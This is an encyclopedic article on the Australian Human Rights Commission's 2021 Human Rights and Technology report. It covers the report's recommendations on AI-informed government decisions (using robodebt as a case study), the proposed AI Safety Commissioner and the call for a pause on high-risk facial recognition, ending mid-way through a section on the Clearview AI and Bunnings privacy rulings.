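# The Australian Human Rights Commission's Human Rights and Technology report and its proposed AI Safety Commissioner

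## The inquiry of 2018 to 2021 and the reception of its report

The Human Rights and Technology project was an Australian public inquiry into how artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies affect human rights. It ran from 2018 to 2021 under Edward Santow, then Australia's Human Rights Commissioner, and its final report made 38 recommendations. The best known are for rules on decisions made with AI, a temporary halt to high-risk facial recognition, and a new public office, the AI Safety Commissioner.

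The Australian Human Rights Commission, which held the inquiry, is the country's independent national human rights institution. Under the *Australian Human Rights Commission Act 1986*, it can inquire into practices that may breach human rights, try to conciliate complaints and advise the responsible minister on laws that Parliament should make. It cannot make law or require a government to follow its advice.

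### How the project ran

The trade publication iTnews reported on the project in February 2018, and the Commission released an issues paper that July to gather views. Its January 2019 white paper with the World Economic Forum asked whether Australia needed a new organisation to lead on responsible innovation. The discussion paper of December 2019 made 29 proposals. SBS's *Why Australia's peak human rights body is worried about artificial intelligence* led with one of them, a moratorium on certain uses of AI. In November 2020 the Commission published a technical paper on algorithmic bias, in which decision tools produce outputs that treat some people unfairly, often because of statistical bias.

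*Human Rights and Technology Final Report* (Farthing, Howell and colleagues, 2021), which Commission staff wrote with Santow, lists four major partners that contributed expertise, some money and help in kind: the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills, the legal publisher LexisNexis, the University of Technology Sydney and the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade. An Expert Reference Group of twelve met quarterly and advised on strategy, consultation and the recommendations. Its members included the AI researcher Toby Walsh, the anthropologist Genevieve Bell and the former Chief Scientist Alan Finkel. People close to government and business were therefore involved from early on, though the Commission took sole responsibility for the conclusions.

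The Commission also held roundtables, took written submissions and paid for a national survey of 1,058 adults in July 2020. Between 74% and 78% of them said they would trust an automated decision at least a little more if it came with safeguards such as a human check or stronger legal rights. (Few people would say that a safeguard lowers their trust, so the figure is better evidence that the public likes safeguards than of how much trust they would really create.)

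Santow sent the final report to the Attorney-General, Christian Porter, on 1 March 2021. It became public on 27 May, when the government tabled it in Parliament, as Sadler reported in *HRC calls for an AI Safety Commissioner*.

### Human rights law as the standard

By 2021 there were many sets of principles for AI, including eight voluntary ones that the Australian Government had issued in 2019. The Commission thought such principles were useful but insufficient. Ethical frameworks "cannot be a substitute for the law", it wrote in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Human Rights and Technology* (2021), a fact sheet for a United Nations review of Australia's record. The final report therefore took its standard from the seven core human rights treaties that Australia has joined, which bind the government whether or not a company or department has agreed to any principles.

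To turn treaties into a way of working, Farthing and colleagues used five headings known as the PANEL principles, which other human rights bodies also use:

- Participation: the people a technology affects have a say in decisions about it.
- Accountability: someone monitors whether governments and companies meet human rights standards, and there are means of enforcing them.
- Non-discrimination and equality: anti-discrimination principles apply to the technology, with particular attention to vulnerable people.
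- Empowerment: people understand how the technology affects them and can get a review or a remedy.
- Legality: the law treats human rights as enforceable when new technology is in use.

One practical argument for this approach was that human rights law is much the same everywhere, which makes it a ready basis for cooperation between countries. Some businesses were still uneasy. Telstra, the telecommunications company, wanted Australian rules to match those of other developed countries, so that users of systems sold worldwide would not have to pay for separate Australian compliance. Shared treaties only partly address that concern, because two countries can sign the same treaty and pass quite different laws under it.

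Brookes notes in *National rights law needed to reduce AI risk* that Australia is the only liberal democracy without a national human rights act or charter. Australians can enforce little of a treaty in court until Parliament writes it into a statute. Several civil society groups told the inquiry that a charter would protect people best. Without one, the human rights standard depends on new legislation for much of its force, and many of the recommendations are for such legislation.

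The report's central term is "AI-informed decision making". A decision, or the process that leads to it, falls under the term if it meets two conditions:

1. AI is a material factor in it. An official who types up a decision in a word processor that happens to contain AI has not used AI materially. An official who relies on a risk score that a machine produced generally has.
2. It has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. The phrase comes from the European Union's data protection regulation. Losing access to a social security benefit is a legal effect, and an automatic refusal of online credit is a similarly significant one.

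The Commission used "AI" broadly, to cover machine learning and some forms of plain automation, in which a computer applies fixed rules to the facts of a case. A program that uses a formula to calculate what someone owes can therefore count as AI, even if it has learned nothing from data. The Commission left out artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as wide as a human's, because it considered this speculative.

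Farthing and colleagues did not want this definition in a statute. Several submissions, including one from the project's partner Herbert Smith Freehills, had argued that the law should regulate decisions rather than the technology behind them, and the Commission agreed that it would be "problematic" to make legal rights depend on whether a decision involved AI. But Parliament could hardly enact two of the Commission's own recommendations without defining AI. One was a law requiring notice to people when AI is materially used in a decision about them, and the other was a right to independent review of any AI-informed administrative decision (a decision that a government body makes about a person under law).

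### Four parts and 38 recommendations

Farthing, Howell and colleagues (2021), in *Human Rights and Technology Final Report • Summary*, set out the recommendations in four parts:

| Part | Subject | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| A | A national strategy for new technologies | 1 |
| B | AI in decisions: government use (2–8), private use (9–13), standards, impact assessment tools and procurement (14–17), discrimination (18), biometrics and privacy (19–21) | 2–21 |
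| C | The AI Safety Commissioner | 22–23 |
| D | Accessible technology for people with disability | 24–38 |

Parts of the report depend on each other. Six recommendations in Part B name the AI Safety Commissioner as the body, or one possible body, to carry them out. These tasks range from auditing government systems to writing guidance for companies. Most of the report's 38 recommendations are addressed to the Australian Government, but some are addressed to the states, universities, professional bodies or Standards Australia.

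Part D contained fifteen recommendations, the second-largest share, and Sadler's news story on the report did not mention them. Their premise is that people with disability now need digital technology to exercise many of their other rights, so a badly designed website or device can shut them out of work, services and public life. In Recommendation 24, the Commission asked the Attorney-General to make a binding standard for digital communication technology under the Disability Discrimination Act. Recommendation 27 would have required free-to-air and subscription television to carry at least 14 hours a week of audio description, a spoken account of what is on screen for people who cannot see it, rising later to 21. In Recommendation 33, the Commission asked NBN Co, the company that runs the national broadband network, to offer a cheaper rate to people with disability who are short of money.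 The three needed action from a minister, Parliament and a company respectively. The government published no answer to any of them, and it is unclear whether any came about another way.

### Reception

Early responses to the report were warm. The iTnews article *Human Rights Commission calls for temporary ban on 'high-risk' govt facial recognition* called it "landmark" and "long-awaited". Law firms, whose clients would have had to follow the new rules, responded calmly. Gilbert + Tobin's *Human rights meet artificial intelligence* described the recommendations as "reasonably moderate" compared with some of the digital platform regulation under discussion overseas. North's *Unpacking the Australian Human Rights Commission's recommendations for AI regulation*, from Corrs Chambers Westgarth, presented them as a way to stop the law treating AI-informed decisions differently from human ones. That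 description fits much of Part B, but not the facial recognition moratorium, which singles out a technology.

### Recommendation 1 and the government's own plans

In Recommendation 1, the Commission tried to get human rights into the "Digital Australia Strategy", which a taskforce in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet was already writing. The strategy was meant to make Australia a leading digital economy and society by 2030. The Commission wanted it to promote regulation that upholds human rights, public education about the human rights effects of new technology, funding for innovation that complies with human rights, and practical steps that included the AI Safety Commissioner.

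On 6 May 2021, the government launched a Digital Economy Strategy with the same 2030 goal and almost $1.2 billion in funding. Santow had sent the Commission's report to the Attorney-General two months earlier, but it became public three weeks after the launch. ITPro's *Australia plans to become a leading digital economy by 2030* listed digital skills, cyber security and a National AI Centre among what the money would fund. Social sector groups complained that week that the strategy did not put digital inclusion at its core, as Tran (2021) reported in *The Digital Economy Strategy is not enough*. A year later, the Australian Government (2022) described the strategy as a "living document" and added $1.1 billion. The achievements it listed included the launch of the AI centre and the expansion of the Consumer Data Right, which gives customers more control over data about them.

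The strategy's AI plan, the Department of Industry, Science, Energy and Resources' *Australia's AI Action Plan* (2021), published that June, shows more clearly how the government weighed human rights against growth. The department gave four reasons for building up AI: productivity and prosperity, jobs, solutions to real-world problems, and the growth of new businesses and sectors. It discussed human rights separately, in a chapter on responsible and inclusive AI, which said the 2019 ethics principles affirmed Australia's commitment to AI that respects human rights. Jane Hume, the minister for the digital economy, likewise said in GovTech Review's *Leading the way in AI* that the principles would seek to ensure that AI systems respect human rights, with transparency and human oversight. The principles were voluntary, an approach the Commission had just called insufficient.

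The budget points the same way. The plan contained $124.1 million of new money for AI, and four programmes account for all of it:

- $53.8 million for the National AI Centre and four centres to help smaller firms adopt AI
- $33.7 million for AI projects on national problems
- $24.7 million for graduate scholarships
- $12 million for AI projects in the regions

None of the four is in the chapter on responsible AI. The new AI measures in that chapter were case studies from a trial of the ethics principles with six companies, representation in international forums, and promotion of AI's benefits to business and the public. The Department of Industry, Science, Energy and Resources expected firms that won grants for the national projects to adopt the principles, which gave the principles slightly more weight in those projects. The department also pointed to a review of the Privacy Act, which could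 lead to binding law.

The department wrote one sentence about the Commission's work, stating that the government "will also consider the recently completed report". Christian Porter, the minister who signed the foreword, had been Attorney-General when Santow addressed the report to him in March, and had moved to the industry portfolio by June. The government produced a national strategy and paid for skills and adoption, but Recommendation 1 failed on its main point because the protection of rights was left mostly to voluntary principles and unfinished reviews.

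### The response that did not come

In March 2023, nearly two years after the report was tabled, Biometric Update's *Australian commission calls for human rights law to curb AI bias* noted that it had "yet to receive a government response". Brookes wrote that it "never received" one. Both stories covered the launch of the same later Commission paper, so they may not be independent of each other, and neither cites a statement from Parliament or the Attorney-General's Department. Still, no formal response from before or after that date has been found. The government that received the report lost office in May 2022, and its successor had no duty to respond.

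No law required either government to respond to the report. Section 46 of the Australian Government's 1986 Act obliges the minister to lay a report of this kind before both Houses of Parliament within 15 sitting days of receiving it, but does not mention a reply. Senate rules do give the government three months to respond to reports by parliamentary committees, but that requirement is weak in practice. According to Pearls and Irritations' *Australia's human rights report has been quietly buried*, a joint committee that had recommended a national human rights act was still waiting for a response after eighteen months. A Senate committee on AI reported in November 2024, and the Australian Government (2026) tabled its formal response on 1 April 2026, more than a year late.

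The Commission could now only repeat its case whenever a government asked for views. When the industry department consulted on AI regulation in 2023, the Commission replied with *The Need for Human Rights-centred Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which had separate chapters on the AI safety commissioner, the right to reasons for automated decisions, facial recognition and human rights impact assessments. In 2026 the Commission was still presenting the 2021 report as its roadmap for ethical innovation.

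## Accountability for decisions made with AI

During the Commission's inquiry, the Australian Government abandoned robodebt, a large automated scheme for recovering social security debts. Farthing and colleagues made it the first case study in the final report. It is also a good test of Recommendations 2 to 8, which cover what a government body should have to do when it uses AI to make an administrative decision.

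### How robodebt produced false debts

Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, calculates them each fortnight and reduces them when a person earns more in that fortnight. The tax office records income by the year. Robodebt's program compared the two sets of records. If they differed and the person did not send in payslips explaining the difference, the program spread the yearly income evenly over the fortnights and treated the average as the person's real earnings. This works for someone on a steady wage, but many people on benefits have irregular work, so their average can differ from what they earned in a given fortnight.

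For example, a person might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lose the job, then claim a benefit for 13 fortnights and truthfully report no income. The tax office's yearly figure of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight, so the person seems to have hidden $1,000 in every fortnight on the benefit. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of earnings above $100 (round numbers, for illustration), the program calculates an overpayment of $450 a fortnight and sends a bill for $5,850, although the person owes nothing.

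In May 2020 the government said it would refund $721 million to 373,000 people. That November it agreed to settle a class action by paying a further $112 million in compensation and dropping $398 million in debts it had wrongly raised.

### Before an agency uses a system

In Recommendation 2, the Commission asked for a law requiring a human rights impact assessment, a study of how a system may affect people's rights, before any agency uses AI for administrative decisions. The agency would have to consult the public, especially the people whom the system was most likely to affect, and answer four questions:

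- Does the system comply with Australia's human rights treaties?
- Does it automate any part of the decision that calls for discretion?
- Can human decision makers review the results?
- Does legislation authorise and govern it?

The agency should go ahead only if it was confident that the system would not breach human rights. Australia already had similar procedures, such as privacy impact assessments. Canada had gone further in one respect. Its directive on automated decisions sorts systems into four levels of impact and requires a human to make the final decision at the top two, whereas Recommendation 2 attaches no fixed consequence to a level of risk.

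The question about discretion arises because many laws require an official to weigh a person's circumstances, which is hard to reduce to rules. Justice Melissa Perry, whom Farthing and colleagues quote, feared that governments would replace discretion with fixed rules just to make automation possible. Robert French, a former Chief Justice, thought a machine learning system could exercise "a kind of discretionary function". If French is right, an agency could automate some discretionary decisions without rewriting the law, but it would still have to show that the system weighed the right factors.

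An honest answer to the question about legislation would have stopped robodebt. In a Federal Court case in November 2019, the government accepted that averaging alone could not establish a debt. A Royal Commission, a public investigation with strong powers to obtain evidence, found in July 2023 that the social services department had legal advice against averaging in 2014, before the scheme began. A department that goes ahead despite such advice could also write itself a favourable impact assessment, and Recommendation 2 does not require anyone outside the agency to approve one. Consultation would probably have been the better protection, since casual workers and welfare lawyers could have explained at once what was wrong with averaging. A few submissions to the inquiry called public consultation too slow and costly, but that objection looks weak for any system on the scale of robodebt, which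 led to $721 million in refunds.

### Notice, reasons and a technical explanation

Recommendation 3 would require agencies to tell people when AI had played a material part in a decision about them and how they could challenge it. In the Commission's 2020 survey, 85% of respondents thought it important to know that a computer program had made a decision about them. Critics pointed to the cost and to "notice fatigue", in which people get so many notices that they stop reading them. The Attorney-General's Department raised the same problem in its 2024 consultation paper, *Use of automated decision-making by government*, but accepted notice as a general principle. Under robodebt, telling people that a computer had calculated their debt would have helped them little on its own. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found in 2017 that the scheme's letters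 needed to be clearer and to give people enough information to respond.

Reasons would have been much more useful. Where an Act requires written reasons for a decision, section 25D of the *Acts Interpretation Act 1901* requires the decision maker to set out the findings on important questions of fact and refer to the evidence for them. For the worker in the example, the finding would have been that they earned $1,000 in each fortnight on the benefit, and the evidence would have been a yearly income divided by 26. Anyone who had been out of work for those fortnights could have seen the mistake.

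In Recommendation 6, the Commission wanted the law to make clear that a right to reasons applies however an agency reaches its decision. It also wanted people to have a right to request a technical explanation that an expert could check. An agency's plain reasons may not match what its system did, and an expert could use the technical explanation to find out. In a consumer case about the hotel booking site Trivago, four computer scientists explained to the Federal Court how the company's algorithm chose its recommendations. Few people in a dispute over a benefit could pay for that, and some legal scholars have suggested that the government supply neutral experts. Companies including Amazon Web Services objected that technical explanations could expose confidential information. One alternative put to the inquiry was an independent professional review, which would check the system without releasing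 its details widely.

Under Recommendation 5, the government would make no administrative decision, with or without AI, unless it could generate "reasons or a technical explanation" for the person affected. The Commission accepted that some forms of AI could not meet this test and thought that the government should not use them for such decisions. The rule is broader than Recommendation 6, which protects only existing rights to reasons, because Australian law does not require reasons for every administrative decision. But the word "or" weakens the rule, because an agency could comply by offering an explanation that only a specialist can follow. The rule would also not have prevented robodebt, which relied on an easily explained calculation, dividing annual income by 26 to estimate fortnightly income.

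### Whether an automated output is a decision

Rights to reasons and review usually apply to a "decision", and a computer's output may not be one in law. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax officer had used a computer program to generate a letter about a man's tax debt. A majority of the Full Federal Court held that the letter was not a decision it could review under the *Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977*. The majority said that a decision needs "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward expression of it. Justice Kerr disagreed, arguing that the legal idea of a decision must change as technology changes how agencies decide.

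Farthing and colleagues thought the ruling may simply confirm that only people with legal authority can make binding decisions, which is a useful check on automation. But they also saw a risk. If someone acts on an automated letter from an agency and an official then makes a binding decision that contradicts it, the person may be unable to hold the agency to the letter.

The report discusses *Pintarich* under court review and does not link it to Recommendation 6, but the same gap affects reasons, because if there is no decision, there may be nothing to give reasons for. Recommendation 6 would therefore state in legislation that "decision" includes decisions made with automation and AI. This would only partly close the gap, because section 25D is about the content of reasons, while *Pintarich* turned on a different Act. On access to the courts, the Commission only warned that reform might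 become necessary. Parliament has been dealing with automation one law at a time. Social security law has let the head of the department use computer programs to make decisions since 2001, and the Attorney-General's Department counted 46 Acts with provisions that authorise automated decisions. They differ in their safeguards, and some have none.

### Lighter rules for companies

Companies seldom have to give reasons for their decisions, and Recommendations 9 to 13 would place lighter requirements on them than the report proposes for government. A company would have to notify people when it makes an AI-informed decision about them. The law would presume that whoever is responsible for a decision is liable for it, whatever technology they used, unless there was good reason to place the liability elsewhere. If a court or regulator ordered a company to produce information and the company's AI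 made that impossible, it could draw an adverse inference, meaning that it could assume the missing information would have been unfavourable to the company. Impact assessments would stay voluntary, and research centres would work on making AI easier to explain. The final report's executive summary also calls for legislation to prohibit "black box" AI in company decisions, and for a practical way to appeal against such decisions, but the list of recommendations includes neither. The chapter on companies calls opaque AI "unacceptable" in decisions that affect people's legal rights, but its remedy is the adverse inference, so a company could keep using an opaque system if it accepted that it might lose some disputes.

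### Merits review and the audit

Under Recommendation 8, anyone subject to an AI-informed administrative decision would generally have a right to merits review, in which an independent tribunal reconsiders the case and can replace the decision with a better one. Courts, by contrast, review only whether the agency acted lawfully, and usually send an unlawful decision back to the agency to remake. The Commission would have allowed rare exceptions to merits review, for example for national security. Some submissions, including one from the Commonwealth Bank, pointed out that human intervention can introduce errors as well as remove them. This objection applies more strongly to routine human checks than to a tribunal, which hears a case because someone has disputed the result.

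Robodebt raises a harder problem, because the people it affected already had a right to merits review. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in 2017 that averaging could not prove a debt. Carney later argued that the government evaded rulings like this one. It accepted its losses in individual cases and did not appeal. An appeal would have risked a published ruling with wider authority. The tribunal did not publish its first-level social security decisions, so other people with the same kind of debt could not easily learn of them, and the scheme continued for more than two years after Carney's ruling. If Carney is right, Recommendation 8 would give more people a right to merits review, which had failed to stop Robodebt.

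The best reply is that merits review did its job. People who appealed and won no longer had to pay a false debt, and without the tribunal they would have needed to go to court, which is slower and costs far more. But the tribunal had no duty to publish such rulings, and the department had no duty either to appeal or to change its practice for everyone. Parliament could add both duties to a right of review, although Recommendation 8 includes neither. The reply convincingly defends merits review for the person who uses it, but it does not make review a good way to protect hundreds of thousands of people, most of whom will never appeal. The Attorney-General's Department conceded this in 2024, when it wrote that robodebt had shown how much harm can happen before review stops it.

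In Recommendation 4, the Commission asked for a public audit of every current or proposed use of AI-informed decision making by or for federal agencies, including how the agencies had tested and monitored each system. The audit would not depend on anyone appealing a decision. The Commission suggested that its proposed AI Safety Commissioner carry it out. Microsoft thought the audit would be a major undertaking and preferred to build up agencies' ability to manage the risks. New Zealand had published a review of its departments' algorithms in 2018, so the idea was at least practical for a smaller government.

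Australia still lacks such a picture. In January 2026 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which oversees privacy and freedom of information, published a review of the websites of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they did so, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Nine more mentioned automated decisions without confirming that they used them, and none of the 23 had published a policy on how it used the technology. The OAIC checked only what agencies disclosed, a much smaller job than testing whether their systems work.

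### From the Royal Commission to a promised framework

The Robodebt Royal Commission made two recommendations on automated decisions. Recommendation 17.1 was that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. The commission said that people should have a clear path to review, departmental websites should explain in plain language how the automation works, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. Recommendation 17.2 was that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

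Neither recommendation mentions the Australian Human Rights Commission. They overlap with its proposals on review and audit, and go further in one respect, because experts could examine an algorithm before anyone asked for an explanation of a decision. But general information on a website is weaker than a notice to the person concerned, and Recommendation 17.1 does not mention impact assessments.

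The government agreed in 2023 to consider the framework, Brookes reported in *Govt urged to act on automated decision-making reform*. It also committed to "considering" a new or expanded oversight body, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. These promises were easy to keep, because the Royal Commission had asked the government only to consider the framework and the body.

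The Attorney-General's Department then consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025. Its paper covered most of the topics in Recommendations 2 to 8, including risk assessments before use, notice, reasons and review. It set out three options for review: internal and external review of every automated decision, external review alone, or external review only where a human's decision could also be reviewed externally. The second is close to Recommendation 8. The third would avoid giving people more rights to challenge a computer's decision than an official's, but it would leave the current gaps in review. The department was unenthusiastic about a new duty to give reasons, which it thought would often duplicate existing law. It also warned that publishing an agency's full rules could help people commit fraud.

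The paper cites the Australian Human Rights Commission's final report once, in a footnote to Recommendation 8. The footnote supports a point about human intervention in automated systems. Recommendation 8 is about merits review, but the department's discussion of merits review does not mention the report. Santow could also contribute to the debate as co-director of the Human Technology Institute (2025), which told the department that both policy and law reform were necessary.

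Progress since then has been slow. The Attorney-General's Department's consultation page, *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024), lists 46 stakeholders and more than 40 submissions, and an August 2025 update said the department would use the feedback. In July 2026 the government announced a set of AI safety priorities. *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (Pollock, 2026) reported that one priority was for the Attorney-General to lead work on a framework for automated decisions, which the department had been working on since at least 2024. No government bill appears to have followed by early December 2026.

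Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on a parliament-tracking site, agencies would have to assess risks and explain automated decisions to the people affected, and generally could not automate discretionary judgements. No other bill has come as close to Recommendations 2 and 6, but it is unlikely to pass without the government's support.

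Agencies have continued to automate in the meantime. In November 2025 the health department made it compulsory to use a tool that decides how much support older people qualify for. Human assessors collected the data but could not override the result, iTnews reported, and by July 2026 the department had received 834 requests for internal review. The Senate had passed a bill to restore the assessors' judgement, but the lower house had not yet voted on it. Another 2026 bill, on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, would let computers make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising discretion. Santow objected that it would make automated decisions harder to review. Recommendation 2 was meant to make agencies examine this kind of automation before introducing it.

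### Disclosure under policy and privacy law

Australia did adopt two narrower measures. The September 2024 version of the *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* requires agencies to publish statements about how they approach and use AI. These statements are more useful to a researcher or journalist than to someone with a debt letter, who learns nothing from them about their own case.

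The other measure is a binding law that also covers companies. In September 2023 the government agreed to 38 of the 116 proposals in a review of the Privacy Act and promised laws on automated decisions, as iTnews' *Gov to make automated decision-making transparent* reported. According to the law firm MinterEllison, the resulting Act received Royal Assent on 10 December 2024, and its disclosure duty starts on 10 December 2026. Government agencies and the companies that the Privacy Act covers will then have to disclose certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty applies, as Gilbert + Tobin explain, where a computer program uses personal information to make a decision that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it. The duty can therefore apply even when a human makes the final decision.

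The duty is still weaker than the notices proposed in Recommendations 3 and 10. A bank will have to describe the kinds of decision it automates, but it need not tell a customer that a computer refused her loan. The government also agreed to give people a right to ask how an automated decision was made, but it left that right out of the 2024 Act and deferred it to later reforms. It released draft legislation for the next round of privacy reform on 31 August 2026.

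The OAIC (2026) attributes the new duty to consultation during the Privacy Act review. The government's description of the duty used the same test as the Commission, a "legal or similarly significant effect". But the Commission had borrowed that test from European law, and the government could have done the same, so the shared wording doesn't show that the duty came from the Commission.

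## The moratorium on high-risk facial recognition

The Commission accepted that organisations could continue most uses of AI while Parliament improved the rules. It was stricter about biometric technology, which identifies people, or tries to infer things about them, from physical characteristics such as the face, fingerprints or gait. It called for a law on this technology in Recommendation 19, and for a moratorium on high-risk uses until that law was in force in Recommendation 20.

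### One-to-one and one-to-many recognition

One-to-one facial recognition compares a face with a single stored photograph to check that someone is who they claim to be. It is used to unlock phones and to open the automatic gates at passport control. One-to-many recognition searches a database of faces to identify someone.

Searching for a face among many photographs produces more errors than checking it against one, largely because every extra photograph is another chance of a false match. Suppose a system wrongly matches two different people once in 100,000 comparisons. A stranger who picks up your phone will almost never unlock it. But if police compare a passer-by with a watchlist of 10,000 people, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 9.5% (treating the comparisons as independent). Police can lower this chance by requiring a closer resemblance before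 the system alerts them, but they will then miss more of the people they are looking for.

### Surveillance, profiling and unequal error

The main worries the Australian Human Rights Commission heard about facial recognition included mass surveillance and profiling. If police can identify everyone at a protest, some people will stay at home, which harms freedom of assembly even if officers never arrest anyone. Organisations can also combine a person's face with other data to infer their race, age or health, then single out people with the same traits for checks.

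The remaining worry was that facial recognition was generally less accurate for women and for people from racial minorities. Developers often train these systems on very few photographs of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, which makes errors about them more likely. Collecting more photographs might help, but people whom the technology has already harmed have good reason to refuse.

A note in the final report gives figures from an independent review of trials by London's Metropolitan Police in 2018 and 2019. The software produced 42 matches, with these results:

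- A human operator rejected 16 as not credible.
- Officers lost 4 people in the crowd.
- Officers wrongly stopped 14 people.
- Officers correctly stopped 8 people.

Of the 22 people whom officers stopped, 14 (64%) were the wrong person. Human checks, a common safeguard, also look weak on these figures. Even if the operators were right about all 16 matches they rejected, they let through 14 of the 30 known false matches.

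The technology has improved much since then. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reported 962 arrests and ten false alerts in the year to September 2025, from scans of more than three million faces. Officers did not stop four of the ten people misidentified, and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. According to the local news site South East Londoner, the false alert rate fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, apparently as a share of all alerts.

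The evidence on unequal error is less reassuring. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported that eight of those ten people were black. The police replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. But even if half of the people scanned had been black and the errors had fallen at random, eight or more out of ten would happen only about 5% of the time. A biased algorithm is one possible explanation, but the Commission quoted a British government advisory body's finding that false matches also depend on who is on the watchlist and who walks past the camera. Being stopped by police does an innocent person the same harm whichever of these caused the false match.

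### What the pause would have covered

The Commission addressed Recommendation 20 to the federal, state and territory governments. Each would pause the use of facial recognition and other biometric technology in two situations:

- in decision making that has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person
- wherever else the technology puts human rights at high risk, with police work as the main example

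The moratorium would end once the law proposed in Recommendation 19 took effect. That law would cover the same two situations and expressly protect human rights, and governments would have to consult the community, industry and expert bodies in depth before passing it. The moratorium would not cover unlocking a phone, because a mistake is usually just an annoyance. It could apply to some companies and schools, because it would not be limited to government users.

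The December 2019 proposal was narrower. It covered facial recognition but not other biometric technology, and it applied to high-risk decisions, with no separate test of high risk to human rights.

This extra test matters for surveillance that leads to no decision. Suppose police identify everyone at a protest and store the names, but do not arrest anyone or refuse anyone a benefit. A moratorium on decisions alone would allow this. The second situation in Recommendation 20 seems to cover it, but the Australian Human Rights Commission also wrote that the moratorium would apply "only to uses of such technology to make decisions" affecting legal or similarly significant rights. That limit is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own case for reform, which included the growing risk of mass surveillance. In practice the limit may matter less than it appears to, since police have little reason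 to scan a crowd if they are not allowed to act on the matches. It would still matter where the purpose of scanning is to collect information.

The Commission accepted that facial recognition has good uses. Investigators have used it to detect child exploitation, human trafficking and fraud, and to identify missing people, including after the bushfires of 2019–20. Recommendation 20 has no exception for any of these uses. Identifying a missing child is not obviously a decision with a legal effect on the child, but it is police work, the recommendation's example of high risk. A government that adopted this wording would have had to work out whether the moratorium covered such searches.

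Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the Commonwealth Bank and Herbert Smith Freehills opposed even a limited moratorium. Opponents argued that it could create uncertainty and slow adoption, to the disadvantage of Australian people and industry. This objection was weaker coming from Microsoft and Amazon, because both companies announced pauses on police use of their facial recognition products in June 2020. KPMG doubted that a pause would work when the technology was already in use. This is a fair concern about enforcement, although a government can at least order its own police to stop using the technology.

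### Identity matching and the model law

No Australian government appears to have adopted the moratorium. The closest measure in federal law restricts one national system. The *Identity Verification Services Act 2023* authorises a federal department to run services that check people's identities against government records such as passports and driver licences. Companies and agencies can use the one-to-one service under agreements that contain privacy safeguards. The Act allows one-to-many searches only to protect people with legally assumed identities, such as undercover officers, and people in witness protection.

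That restriction closely matches the Commission's view that one-to-many searches are more dangerous, but the Commission was probably not its source. The government had introduced broader bills in 2018 and 2019, and both lapsed. *Federal Government seeks to legislate document and face matching verification services*, by the law firm Mallesons, attributes the failure of the 2019 bill partly to widespread fears that one-to-many matching would permit mass surveillance. A bipartisan parliamentary committee had criticised that bill's privacy protections in October 2019, two months before the Commission published its discussion paper.

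The Act also came late, after organisations had used the one-to-one face service 2.6 million times in 2022–23, according to Information Age's *Govt ploughs ahead with facial recognition system*. It governs only the department's own services, so it does not cover a police force searching its own photographs.

Santow left the Commission in 2021 for the University of Technology Sydney, where he worked on a fuller answer to Recommendation 19. In *Facial Recognition Technology*, Davis, Perry and Santow (2022) set out a "model law", an outline from which a government could draft a bill. They listed the Commission's report first among their influences, but they had reservations about moratoriums, calling the sort that San Francisco had imposed on its police "a limited and blunt instrument" that can leave many uses unregulated.

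Under the model law, anyone who develops or uses a facial recognition system would first complete an impact assessment and, with a few exceptions for low-risk uses, register it with a regulator. The assessment would weigh five things: where the system operates, what it does, how well it performs, what part it plays in decisions, and whether people have freely consented. The result is one of three levels of risk:

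| Risk | Main consequences |
|---|---|
| Base-level | Privacy Act duties without the usual exemptions, notice and consent in most cases, and a technical standard |
| Elevated | Also human review of significant decisions, staff training, and a duty of care to the people scanned |
| High | A ban, unless the regulator authorises the use, it is genuine research, or it falls under special rules for police and security agencies, including a "face warrant" |

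This model addresses two weaknesses of Recommendation 20. Because decisions are only one of the five factors, a system that watches a public square without making decisions could still count as high-risk. A face warrant would also give police a lawful way to look for a missing child. The drawback is complexity, since much depends on organisations assessing themselves honestly, although the public and the regulator could challenge a rating. Davis and colleagues asked the federal Attorney-General to introduce a bill, and the Human Rights Law Centre's *Australia needs dedicated facial recognition technology law* supported the call. No government bill based on the model appears to have followed by early December 2026.

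### Clearview AI, Bunnings and Kmart

Australia had no dedicated facial recognition law, so the privacy regulator, the OAIC, had to apply the general rules of the Privacy Act. In 2021 it found that the American company Clearview AI had breached the Act by collecting Australians' faces from the internet without consent to build a searchable database. It also found against the Australian Federal Police, whose officers had tried Clearview's tool without a privacy impact assessment. A tribunal largely upheld the finding against Clearview in 2023, and the company then dropped its challenge. In 2024 the OAIC announced it would take no further action. The case established that scraping faces was unlawful but left unclear whether Australia could make a foreign company delete the images.

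Bunnings, a hardware chain, ran the most important test. Between November 2018 and 2021 it scanned everyone who entered 63 of its stores, hundreds of thousands of customers in all, according to InDaily's *Bunnings hails landmark victory over use of facial tech* (2026). The system compared each face with a list of people the company considered high-risk. In 2024 the Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, ruled this unlawful. Customers had not consented, signs were unclear or missing, and staff training and written policies were inadequate, according to Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all*. Kind also thought scanning so many people was out of proportion to the crime it might prevent.

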